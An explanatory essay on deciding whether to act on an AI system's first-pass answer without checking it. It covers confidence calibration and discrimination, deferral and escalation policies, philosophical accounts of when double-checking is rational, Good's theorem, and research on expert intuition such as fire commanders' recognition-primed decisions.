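# Acting on an AI system's first answer: confidence, calibration and when checking can wait

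## What a first-pass answer is and what it means to leave it unchecked

A first-pass answer is the answer an AI system gives before any further reasoning, revision or outside check. Examples include the "billing" label a program assigns to an incoming email, a chatbot's reply to a question about a date, and a function a coding assistant writes on request. Many such systems also give a confidence, which is a probability that the answer is right. Someone, usually the firm or agency that runs the system, then has to decide whether to act on the answer without checking it, act on it and check it later, or hold it back until someone has checked it.

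Fast models now answer in a fraction of a second for almost no money. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that picks from options supplied by its user. The 346,009 requests took an average of 0.36 seconds each and cost US$9.15 in total. A check by a person costs several dollars, even when it is brief. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated reviews of benefit claims that take 5 to 10 minutes of staff time at $40 an hour, or about $3 to $7 each.

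What counts as a first-pass answer depends on how someone runs the model. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked the open model Qwen3 for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. Qwen3 wrote out its reasoning before answering in one mode and answered immediately in another, and only the immediate answer is a first pass.

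### Labels, short answers and drafts

The simplest kind of first-pass answer is a label chosen from a fixed set of options. Jev gives only this kind of answer. It is a decision model, which means it returns a probability for each option and writes no text. Deußer and colleagues found that it chose correctly 89.5% of the time on one set of user requests with 151 possible labels, including one for "none of these". A choice counts as correct if it matches the label in the reference data, though the reference labels can themselves be poor. Jev scored only 58.5% on a collection of texts sorted by emotion, where the reference labels came from hashtags.

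A short factual answer, such as a name or a number, is harder to mark because the system can write the same fact in several ways. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) used automatic graders to mark five small models' answers to short factual questions and mathematics problems. A human audit of 200 graded answers confirmed the grade for 195. The other five were correct mathematical answers that the grader had rejected because of their formatting.

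A draft of text or code contains many claims, and one can be badly wrong even when most are right. The draft's length is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that a brief reply may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a longer synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. A single confidence figure for the whole draft is hard to interpret because it is unclear what the figure covers. For example, code can work and still be insecure. A developer who accepts code at a stated confidence of 0.8 or more assumes that roughly 80% of it is correct, but *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports that the share that was secure was far below 80%.

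A reviewer can check a draft more or less thoroughly. In an experiment reported in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers caught 32% of the defective drafts with one lookup per draft, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Calling a draft "checked" therefore tells readers little unless they also know how much of it the reviewer looked up.

### Three policies

A user can act on an AI system's first answer and never check it, act on it immediately and check it later, or wait to act until a person or a second system has checked it. Later checks can cover every case or only a sample.

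All three can happen in SNAP, the American programme that helps low-income households buy food, although there the first answer comes from a caseworker rather than a machine. Some states use preauthorization review, in which an experienced colleague checks the caseworker's decision before the agency pays any benefits. Every state also draws a random monthly sample of households already receiving benefits, and auditors re-examine their files and interview them again. States have too few staff to review every case in advance, so many households receive benefits on the caseworker's decision alone, and neither review covers that decision unless the household is later sampled.

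Preauthorization review stops wrong payments, while the federal government uses the monthly sample mainly to measure how often a state gets payments wrong. From October 2027, a state whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the benefit costs itself. A check after the action can therefore be useful even when it is too late to undo the error, because it measures how accurate the unchecked answers are.

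Never checking can be the cheapest policy when errors do little damage. In the environmental case study *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a rule that sent doubtful cases to a reviewer cost slightly more than full automation when a missed case cost 5 units (0.275 against 0.268). When a missed case cost 10 units, the same rule cost 19.2% less than full automation. Checking first takes up the reviewer's time, and Chohlas-Wood warns that it may also slow approvals and burden applicants with requests for documents. Checking also doesn't catch every error. The simulation assumes that an ordinary review of one part of a case has only a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

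Acting now and checking later is faster, but an error can do damage before the check. Checking later also tends to become never checking, because nobody gets round to it.

### Two meanings of "defer"

Much of the research on these choices uses "defer" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In machine learning, it means handing a case over. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces "learning to defer" to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who studied systems that either make a prediction or delegate the decision to a human expert. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the expert may also be another model. Tang and Zheng use the word in the same way in *Typed Decision Models* (2026). They reviewed 28 early papers on decision models and found a recurring design in which the software accepts answers above some confidence level and sends the rest to a stronger model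 or a person.

Handing a case to a reviewer differs from merely declining to answer it. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that work on learning to defer usually models the performance of whoever receives the case. This matters because a poor reviewer may not improve the answer.

When Celik and Al-Hashimi write of deferred examination, they use "deferred" in its everyday sense of "put off". They are writing about AI-assisted research, where a model can produce a literature review or a derivation within moments and an expert may need far longer to establish whether it is sound. They call the validation work still outstanding before anyone can rely on a result "verification debt". In their account, the debt begins when somebody carries an unverified idea into a later claim or decision. A speculative idea may stay unverified without creating debt as long as everyone can see that it is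 provisional. Once the debt has begun, each further step that depends on the idea raises the consequences of an error and makes the idea's original basis harder to reconstruct.

The same reasoning applies to routine work. A mislabelled email does little harm until a clerk issues a refund because of the label. Celik and Al-Hashimi ask that, before a consequential decision, an accountable person either settle the outstanding checks or explicitly accept going ahead without them. They don't ask for exhaustive checking, which they say would bring research to a halt.

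A report that a system "deferred 3,000 cases" could mean that nobody acted on those answers until an expert had ruled on them, or that somebody acted on all of them and left the checking for later. "Escalation" is a clearer term for passing a case to a stronger model or a person before acting, and "deferred check" for checking the answer after acting on it.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

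Anyone who checks only some answers needs an idea of which ones are likely to be wrong, and the confidence figure is the usual guide. How well it predicts errors is a separate question from how accurate the answers are.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It doesn't measure confidence, so a system can be 90% accurate without indicating which 10% of its answers are wrong. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a system is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. TypeSafe AI, the maker of Jev, sets calibration as a training goal, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whether or not the stated percentages match the results.

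A forecaster can be good at calibration and bad at discrimination, or the other way round. Suppose two weather forecasters cover the same 90 days, and it rains on 27 of them. One knows only the climate and says "30%" every morning. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days, but can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The other says "95%" on 30 of the days and "60%" on the remaining 60. It rains on 21 of the 30 days (70%) and 6 of the 60 (10%), so both forecasts are far too high. Yet a person who carries an umbrella only on the "95%" days will have it on 21 of the 27 rainy days.

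The forecaster who overstates is also the one worth correcting. Anyone with a record of past forecasts can learn to read "95%" as 70% and "60%" as 10%. No such rule can improve the forecasts of someone who always says "30%", because a constant figure doesn't distinguish one day from another.

An AI system has to forecast whether its own answer is right. Ghosh and colleagues found that their small models did this much like a forecaster who gives the same probability every time. The models got about 28% of 842 questions right, and their stated confidence, after adjustment, missed the measured accuracy by only about 4 percentage points on average. The gap was small because the adjusted confidence stayed near the overall average; in nine of ten groups of questions, it never rose above 50%. Agreement among ten answers sampled from the same model missed by about 7 points, but it separated right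 answers from wrong ones about twice as well.

A buyer who looked only at the calibration error would have picked the worse signal. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, using a model that is right exactly half the time. If every right answer gets 75% confidence and every wrong one gets 25%, the confidence separates them perfectly, but its average calibration error is 25 points. If every answer gets 50%, the error is zero, but the confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

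Current systems are often overconfident. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev's average confidence exceeded its accuracy on 20 of 22 datasets where it chose among options, though in many cases only slightly. Its confidence still helped show which answers were more likely to be right. On a set of banking queries with 77 possible labels, 79.7% of all its answers were right, compared with 96.3% of the half in which it was most confident.

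Models often overstate their confidence, but not always. Igoe and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 experimental evidence on hypotheses, half of which were true, and let both models reason at length. Each model would rate a randomly chosen true hypothesis above a randomly chosen false one about three times in four. But their probabilities were too low, and overall they scored no better, within the margin of error, than a forecaster who always says 50%. Models can also err in both directions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found them overconfident on the most difficult tasks, but on an easier version that allowed a 20-year margin for error, they stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time.

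Both properties describe groups of answers, so neither can establish that a particular answer is right. In the audit *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), 5 of the 862 English answers to which Jev gave a confidence of 0.97 or more were wrong, as were 6 of the 819 Portuguese answers. That is an excellent record, but the confidence figures don't show which eleven answers were wrong.

### A firm that sorts 10,000 messages

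Suppose a firm receives 10,000 customer messages a day and uses a model to assign each one to a department. The model outputs a confidence level with each label, and the messages fall into three bands. The figures are invented.

| Band | Messages a day | Stated confidence | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 0.99 | 98% |
| B | 3,000 | 0.92 | 88% |
| C | 3,000 | 0.70 | 55% |

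A check by an employee costs $2, and an uncorrected error costs $20. For example, a complaint might sit with the wrong department until the customer writes again or leaves.

The model is overconfident in every band, slightly in A and badly in C, but it ranks the bands in the right order. Real messages would have confidences spread over the whole range, and a lost complaint from a large client would cost far more than a misfiled thank-you note. Most firms also don't have the figures in the last column of the table. Stated confidence comes with every message at no extra charge, but a firm can learn what share of the labels are right only by paying people to check a sample.

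## When it is reasonable to stop checking

Checking takes time and money, which is reason enough to stop at some point. Philosophers who study knowledge have asked whether it could still be a mistake to keep checking if each further check took no time or money and brought in new evidence.

*Checking Again* (Friedman, 2019) starts with a cook who turns off the stove after breakfast. On the way out, the cook sees that the dial is in the off position. The glance may have been too quick, so the cook looks again. The dial may be broken, so the cook goes back and feels the burner, which is cold. A neighbour then confirms that the stove is off, but the neighbour might be unreliable, so the cook asks a friend to look too.

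The cook's repeated checking clearly wastes a morning. It is harder to say what is wrong with how the cook handles the evidence, because each check adds some, and more evidence is usually better than less. Friedman sets the practical drawbacks aside and looks for a mistake in the handling of evidence.

Friedman argues that a real check, unlike jiggling a lock out of habit, involves wondering about the answer, and people who wonder whether the stove is off have stopped treating the matter as settled. So the cook believes the stove is off, suspends judgement, looks, and then believes it again. But suspending judgement can be unreasonable, just as believing can. A guest who has been chatting with Joe on the sofa, and steps out to fetch snacks, can't sensibly claim to have no view on whether Joe is at the party. Friedman calls such circumstances "suspension-proof" because the evidence is too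 good for doubt. If the cook's evidence keeps improving, it will eventually be that good too, and every check after that will require a doubt that the evidence doesn't support.

The limit applies only to asking, so people may still learn more in other ways. If the building's superintendent happens to phone and mention that the stove is off, the cook can listen and become more confident. Friedman doesn't say how many checks are enough, and she allows that the limit may depend on what is at stake. Knowing the answer isn't enough to reach the limit, since patients hope that a doctor who knows which arm to amputate will still look at the chart. She tentatively suggests that the limit lies near the point where people know the answer and are fully aware that they know it, which is too vague to settle borderline cases.

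### Checking what one already knows

Some philosophers think checking should stop earlier, once a person knows the answer. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008) saw some merit in the claim that a person who knows the coffee pot is off should not go back to check. Whitcomb (2010) compared continuing to inquire once you know with continuing to eat once you are full. If the point of inquiry is to know, someone who already knows has nothing left to look for. It also sounds odd to say "I know that I bought the tickets, but I wonder whether I did."

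In *Why Double-Check?*, Woodard quotes and rejects these views. In one of her examples, Deming knows that she locked her door when she left for work, but walks back and tries it to be sure. Woodard thinks Deming knows this the whole time and is not irrational to check, because some things besides knowledge are worth having.

Checking can make a person more certain of something they already know. Most philosophers accept that people can know things without being absolutely certain of them, since otherwise people would know almost nothing. Checking can also make a belief more resilient, meaning that it holds up better over time and against new evidence. For example, Sam remembers putting a small bottle of hot sauce in his bag on Monday, but he looks on Thursday so that he won't start to doubt it before his trip on Saturday. A check can also make a belief more sensitive to error, meaning that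 the person would be less likely to go on holding it if it were false. Biologists who had found dense bodies in blood platelets with light microscopes looked again with an electron microscope, which works by a different physical process and so could expose a mistake that the light microscopes had produced.

Friedman and Woodard can both allow Deming to walk back to the door, but Friedman thinks she gives up her belief until she has tried the handle, while Woodard thinks she keeps it. Woodard gives the example of two students who both know the answers to many of the questions in a mathematics exam. One finishes early and checks her work, while the other runs out of time. If checking meant giving up the belief, the first student would know less while checking than the student who never checked. This result is awkward for Friedman, though a defender could answer that losing a belief for a few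 minutes does little harm if the student regains it with better support.

Haziza takes a middle position in *Inquiring and Making Sure*. Inquiry aims at knowledge, but people can sensibly pursue a goal they have already reached if they aren't sure they have reached it. A driver may press the lock button three times even though the first press locked the car. Deming is similarly making sure that she knows.

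Jessica Brown (2008) gives a harder case. A surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney. In the afternoon, with the patient on the table, she stops to read the notes. A student asks whether she doesn't know which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course she knows, but that she shouldn't operate before checking the records. If it were a mistake to keep checking what you already know, the surgeon would be making one, and almost nobody thinks she is. She seems to have a duty to look, whereas Deming may choose whether to go back to her door.

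Woodard is cautious about this duty because it might come from the surgeon's job, or from the harm she could do, rather than from any rule about evidence. Woodard needs only the weaker claim that people who know something may still check it. She also grants that checking eventually becomes irrational, but her list of benefits doesn't show when, because Deming could always become a little more certain.

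### When the stakes are high

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath (2007) hold that people know something only if it is rational for them to act as if it were true. Woodard illustrates this with a traveller on Long Island who believes that the train at platform A goes to Manhattan. Boarding the wrong train would be a small nuisance, and asking someone an even smaller one, so it makes sense to ask. By this test, he doesn't know which train is his. Another passenger with the same evidence but no reason to care where the train goes might know. The same answer can therefore be good enough for one use and not for another.

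The surgeon is a problem for this view. If she knows which kidney to remove, she should be able to act on that knowledge, yet she checks first. Weatherson, who defends a version of the view in *Knowledge* (2024), once thought he had to deny either that she knows or that she is right to check. He now accepts both, because people sometimes have good reason to inquire without using everything they know.

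His example is a man who weighs his coffee beans on his best scale and starts to wonder whether it still works. He can't assume that its reading of 24 grams is correct and then use that weight to confirm that the scale works. He needs another scale, and even a less accurate one will do, because it could disagree with the first. The surgeon likewise sets her memory aside and reads the notes, which would show whether she had misremembered. A hospital also has reason to require this check for every operation, since it will prevent some disasters even if most of the checks turn out to be unnecessary.

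Weatherson imagines the surgeon going back to the notes for the seventeenth time, having read them once a minute for the last sixteen minutes. The nurse's defence no longer works, because the first reading guards against a faulty memory, but the seventeenth guards only against having misread the same page sixteen times, which isn't a danger worth guarding against. A check is worth making if it could catch an error that the earlier checks would have missed, and this test is easier to apply than Friedman's limit. Deming's first pull on the door could expose a false memory of locking it, while a second pull would add almost nothing.

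If knowledge depends on stakes, people can lose it when their plans change, even if their evidence stays the same. Critics find this hard to accept, and Weatherson admits that one case is awkward for his own view. A historian takes it for granted in her ordinary work that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066. In her spare time, she investigates a few odd documents that would make sense if it had been in 1067. On Weatherson's view, what she knows doesn't vary from one project to another, so he has to conclude that she doesn't know the date even in her ordinary work. He adds that she still has all her evidence for 1066 and can reason from that.

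The disagreement over the word "know" makes little difference to anyone deciding whether to act. Woodard is sympathetic to the idea that high stakes demand more than knowledge, and Weatherson thinks the stakes help determine whether someone knows, but either view can require the surgeon to check the notes. For Weatherson, whether someone knows also depends on what they would have to give up to check. He compares two people who rely on the same true belief in a decision that puts others at some risk. He thinks one of them knows, because checking would have meant leaving a rescue operation, and the other doesn't, because checking would only have meant leaving a social media feed.

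### Doubts about one's own reliability

Sometimes people learn nothing new about a question but get a reason to doubt how they answered it. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. In the main example of Palmira's *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, Andrea adds up the prices of her dinner in her head and gets $45. Someone trustworthy then tells her that she has taken a pill that very probably makes her arithmetic unreliable, in a way she wouldn't notice. In fact, the pill had no effect and the bill is $45.

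Most people feel that Andrea shouldn't simply carry on believing her answer. A common explanation is that the warning takes away her justification for believing it, but Palmira argues instead that Andrea has a duty to double-check. Pills normally work, so in most situations like hers she would have made a mistake and the bill would be, say, $43. She would stay wrong in those situations if she stuck to her answer, whereas using a calculator would show her the mistake. She can also ask the manager, or check the warning itself by testing for the pill's effects or finding out whether her informant is reliable about pills.

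This duty doesn't lead to endless checking. If Andrea had already used a calculator and asked the manager before she heard the warning about her mental arithmetic, the warning would give her no reason to doubt those results, so she wouldn't need to check again. If she is late to meet a friend at the airport, she should leave without checking, because the practical reasons outweigh the duty. If someone told her that every possible method was unreliable, checking would be pointless, and Palmira leaves such total doubt aside. Weatherson similarly concludes that disagreement from an equally capable colleague is a reason to go over the question by a different method, but that people who have already done so can usually just show their work.

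A witness to a crime can't go back and look again. Roush, in *Second Guessing*, imagines a witness who is 95% confident that John is the murderer and then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Her rule is to "change your confidence to your believed reliability". Suppose, to invent a figure, that witnesses who are 95% confident in such conditions are right 70% of the time. The witness should then be 70% confident. In Roush's notation:

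P<sub>f</sub>(q) = P<sub>i</sub>(q | P<sub>i</sub>(q) = n and PR(q | P<sub>i</sub>(q) = n) = z) = z

Here q is the claim that John is the murderer, and P<sub>i</sub> and P<sub>f</sub> are the witness's confidence in q before and after the correction. The starting confidence is n (0.95), and z (0.70) is what the witness believes is the objective probability of q, given that the witness believes q to degree n. Roush derives the rule from the Principal Principle, which requires people's confidence in a claim to match what they believe is its objective probability. The correction can also raise confidence, since some people are underconfident. Once confidence matches believed reliability, the rule requires no further change.

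The correction is only as good as the estimate of reliability behind it, and Roush wants that estimate to include everything relevant that people know about how they reached their judgement. Relying only on a record of past successes also creates a technical problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* cite a result by Dawid (1982). If forecasters revise their probabilities because a finite record suggests that they are miscalibrated, those probabilities become incoherent (they break the rules of probability). The notes add that an approach using higher-order probabilities, which represents judgements about the record explicitly, avoids this.

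Roush's rule corrects only how confident a person is, so it doesn't replace the duty to double-check. But people who have corrected their confidence can better judge whether they need to check.

### Reliable at what?

Reliability is also the basis of process reliabilism, an influential theory of justified belief that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. Roughly, the theory is that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Good eyesight in daylight is such a process, unlike wishful thinking. The believer doesn't need to know why the process works, or even be able to show that it does. This fits how people use thermometers and calculators, which most of them couldn't explain.

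Any single belief can be described as the result of many different processes. Palmira, who cites Goldman and Richard Feldman (1985) on this problem, gives the example of someone who sees beer in a cupboard. The process could be looking, looking in the cupboard, looking in the cupboard at 5 p.m., or looking in the cupboard at 5 p.m. on a Monday. Each may have a different success rate, and the theory needs a principled way to pick one. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The same difficulty arises in statistics as the reference-class problem, where the probability for a single case depends on the group one compares it with.

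The firm that sorts 10,000 messages a day must choose which group of messages to use when estimating whether each label is right. Over all its messages, 82.1% of the labels are right. A message with a stated confidence of 0.99 also belongs to band A, where 98% are right. If it is in Portuguese and contains two separate complaints, it belongs to a much smaller group in which the model may do badly. The narrowest group contains only this message, and its success rate is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the label is right, which is what the firm is trying to find out. Narrower groups account for more of the differences that matter, but they eventually have too few past cases to measure a success rate.

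Palmira proposes letting the standards of each field settle the grouping. Scientists and mathematicians, for example, have different recognised ways of gathering evidence. The relevant success rate is then the rate under normal conditions, meaning conditions that wouldn't call for a special explanation. This works best in fields with settled habits. It helps less with a new model and an unfamiliar kind of message, because nobody yet knows which conditions are normal for them. The firm can still avoid the worst mistakes if it separates messages by any feature it knows affects the error rate.

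### Good's theorem

In "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, writes that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson was another forerunner, in 1931.

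Suppose someone has to choose an act a without knowing which state of the world s is the true one. P(s) is the probability of each state, and u(a, s) is the value of the act in that state. Choosing at once is worth

V(now) = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s) u(a, s)

If the person can first make an observation with possible results e, the choice is worth

V(look first) = Σ<sub>e</sub> P(e) max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s | e) u(a, s)

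The only difference is where "max" appears. A person who looks first can pick a different act for each result. The act that seemed best beforehand is still available after every result, so the person's choice can't be worth less than that act. Averaged over all the results, that act is worth exactly V(now), so V(look first) is at least as high. It is higher if there is any chance that a result will lead the person to a better act.

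To use invented numbers, suppose the traveller on Long Island is 90% sure that his train leaves from platform A, and otherwise it leaves from B. Taking the wrong train delays him by 30 minutes, so if he boards at A without looking, he loses 3 minutes on average. If he instead follows a departure board that is right 95% of the time, whichever platform is correct, he loses 1.5 minutes on average. Following the board will send him from the right platform to the wrong one 4.5% of the time, but from the wrong one to the right one 9.5% of the time. If the board were right only 80% of the time, he should board at A whatever it showed, because his own belief would still be more reliable, and looking at the board would neither help nor hurt him.

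The proof assumes that the person chooses the act with the highest expected utility and updates by conditionalization, which means that after learning e the person adopts the probabilities previously assigned on the supposition of e. The observation must be free in every sense, including time and worry. It also must not affect the outcome, as when a cook opens the oven to see whether a soufflé has risen and makes it collapse. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion clearly false when stated without such restrictions.

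Graves later showed, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, that the result still holds when the evidence is uncertain. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, under the plausible decision theories now available, it doesn't hold for people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who can only put the chance of rain somewhere between 20% and 60%.

Under the theorem's assumptions, no one ever has a reason to turn down a check that takes no time, effort or money. At worst, the check is useless because no result could change what the person does. If checking should stop before that point, the reason must be the time, effort or money it takes. In practice, this ends most inquiries quite soon, because the possible gain shrinks as people become more certain, while the effort of looking stays the same. If the traveller were 99.9% sure of platform A, even a perfect departure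 board would save him less than two seconds on average, which is too little to justify turning his head.

Friedman mentions Good's result in setting up her puzzle, and this doesn't refute her. Good showed what is worth finding out before acting, while Friedman asks when it is reasonable to keep a question open. The cook can act on Good's practical answer without settling Friedman's philosophical question.

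### When the user knows only the track record

Suppose a clerk at the firm sees the label "billing" with a stated confidence of 0.99. The clerk hasn't read the message and doesn't know how the model works, but knows that 98% of labels with that confidence have been right.

On Friedman's account, the clerk can reasonably keep an open mind about the label, because the clerk can't tell whether it is one of the 2 in 100 that are wrong. It therefore makes sense to open the message to check the label. Rereading the message makes no sense once the clerk has seen that it is a plain question about an invoice.

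Those who think knowledge should end inquiry must first decide whether a record of 98% gives the clerk knowledge. Many philosophers would hesitate, because they deny that someone with a lottery ticket knows it will lose, however long the odds. Woodard can allow the check whether or not the clerk knows the label is right. A belief that rests only on the record isn't sensitive to error in this case, because the clerk would accept the label even if it were wrong. The clerk could fix that by reading the message, but not by looking up the record again. For Fantl and McGrath, and for Weatherson, it also matters what the clerk is about to do. The label may be good enough for forwarding the message but not for closing the customer's account.

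Palmira writes about people who doubt their own reasoning, but the argument extends to a tool they rely on. If the clerk hears that the supplier replaced the model overnight, or that it has started to mislabel invoices, the clerk can no longer rely on the old record and ought to check. Roush's rule adjusts the model's confidence figures, from 0.99 to 0.98 in the best band and from 0.70 to 0.55 in the worst. A reliabilist can accept that the clerk is justified in trusting the label without understanding the model, if the process is reliable. But 98% is the right figure only if this message resembles the ones in the record.

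By Good's theorem, the clerk would have no reason to skip reading the message if reading it were free. Reading it costs the firm $2, so whether to read it depends on how likely the label is to be wrong, how much an error would cost and how often a reader would catch it.

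## Which tasks suit quick judgement

Quick answers are much more likely to be wrong on some questions than on others. Psychologists have studied this in people for decades, because firefighters, nurses and chess players often have to act before they can think a problem through. The psychologists' findings help show which tasks suit a quick answer from an AI, although people and AI systems reach quick answers differently.

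### Two views of expert intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they compared their evidence on when professionals' intuition deserves trust and mostly agreed, although they had expected to disagree.

Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, is the study of experts at work. It grew out of research on chess masters, who can recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and so see a good move without calculating every possibility. In a later study, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that infants were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how they knew. Researchers took the nurses through particular cases and identified a range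 of signs, some of which hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature.

Researchers in Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, compare experts with formulas and expect the experts to do worse. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas had predicted outcomes such as academic success or violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, when he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he went on feeling just as sure about each new candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity.

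The clinicians did poorly partly because they were inconsistent. Goldberg (1970) asked 29 of them to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. The formula contained only that clinician's habits but applied them the same way every time, and on new cases it almost always did better than the clinician.

### Regular cues and practice with feedback

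Kahneman and Klein both accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". The expert notices something familiar from earlier cases and recalls the answer. This can work only if the environment offers valid cues, signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

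A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, so an experienced commander can learn to recognise the danger. Share prices are different, because if public information could predict a price rise, the price would already reflect it. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts made no better long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, because long-term political forecasting lacks cues that experts could learn through practice.

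An environment can have regular patterns even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can still learn which bets are worth making. Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. One early twentieth-century physician often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling the patient's tongue. His predictions were usually right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease himself.

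An expert may be skilled in only part of a job. James Shanteau (1992) listed occupations in which experienced people perform well, including livestock judges, test pilots and astronomers, and others in which they perform poorly, including stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule in most professions. So it is safer to ask whether someone is good at a particular task than whether they are an expert.

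People can't tell whether a task suits quick judgement by how sure they feel. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. About half of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard get this wrong, as do about 90% at somewhat less selective universities, although checking the answer takes seconds. The wrong answer comes to mind in the same way as an expert's correct one, and nothing about the experience reliably distinguishes the two. Confidence often depends on whether the information fits together, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make people very sure.

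In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman and Klein still differed about how far to trust intuition. Kahneman was wary of experts' intuition about nearly unique problems, such as a company's decision to enter a new market. Klein thought such problems had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuition. But he said that nobody should act on a gut feeling without deliberately evaluating it, while Kahneman accepted that people short of time sometimes have to.

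### How fire commanders decide

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters, with an average of 23 years' experience, about incidents that had tested them. The researchers reconstructed each incident and identified 156 points at which the officer in command could have acted differently. The commanders made 78% of these decisions in less than a minute. In 127 cases, they recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually works in it. They compared options in only 18 cases and had to devise a new course of action in the other 11. Most commanders didn't feel they had made a decision at all. To find an alternative, the interviewers sometimes had to ask what a foolish novice might have done.

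Klein (2008) sets out the process as the recognition-primed decision model:

1. The commander considers whether the situation is familiar. If it isn't, the commander looks for more information.
2. A familiar situation brings to mind the cues that matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what people usually do.
3. If events don't match those expectations, the commander reassesses the situation.
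4. If they do match, the commander imagines carrying out the usual action. If it would work, the commander goes ahead. If it would nearly work, the commander adapts it, and if it would fail, the commander considers the next most usual action.

One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The source was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect didn't fit an ordinary house fire.

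Another commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. He imagined fastening the standard harness and realised that turning her over to do it would be dangerous. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason. Then he thought of the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind, and he called for one. He decided in less than a minute, without comparing options side by side. But a ladder belt is made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the slender woman slipped through it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

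Recognition was less useful when firefighters lacked relevant experience. An oil pumping station burned for almost a week, and the local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it. They weighed options in 8 of their 22 decisions, compared with 10 of 134 in the other incidents. Working in groups may explain some of the difference, because people who consult one another have to state their options.

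The study examined how commanders decide and didn't score whether they were right. It relied on their memories of events, some more than five years old, and had no formal measure of whether two people would classify a decision the same way. Klein later tested one prediction of the model on chess players and found that the first moves they thought of were much better than chance. That supports the model, but a better-than-chance move can still lose the game.

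### Judging people in seconds

People can sometimes judge strangers surprisingly well from a few seconds of behaviour, which psychologists call a thin slice. In *Half a Minute*, Ambady and Rosenthal (1993) showed nine students three silent ten-second clips of each of 13 university teachers. The students rated each teacher on 15 qualities, such as warmth and confidence. Their combined ratings correlated at 0.76 with end-of-semester ratings from the teachers' own classes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Adjusting for the teachers' looks lowered this only to 0.74. For another 13 teachers, at a high school, the correlation with the principal's ratings was 0.68.

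These figures describe the average of a group of raters, which is much steadier than one rater's opinion. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent, the nine students' average had a reliability of 0.85 and a single student's rating had 0.36. By the standard statistical formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.5 between one student's impression and the class ratings. The clips predicted what students thought of their teachers, which isn't the same as how much the students learned.

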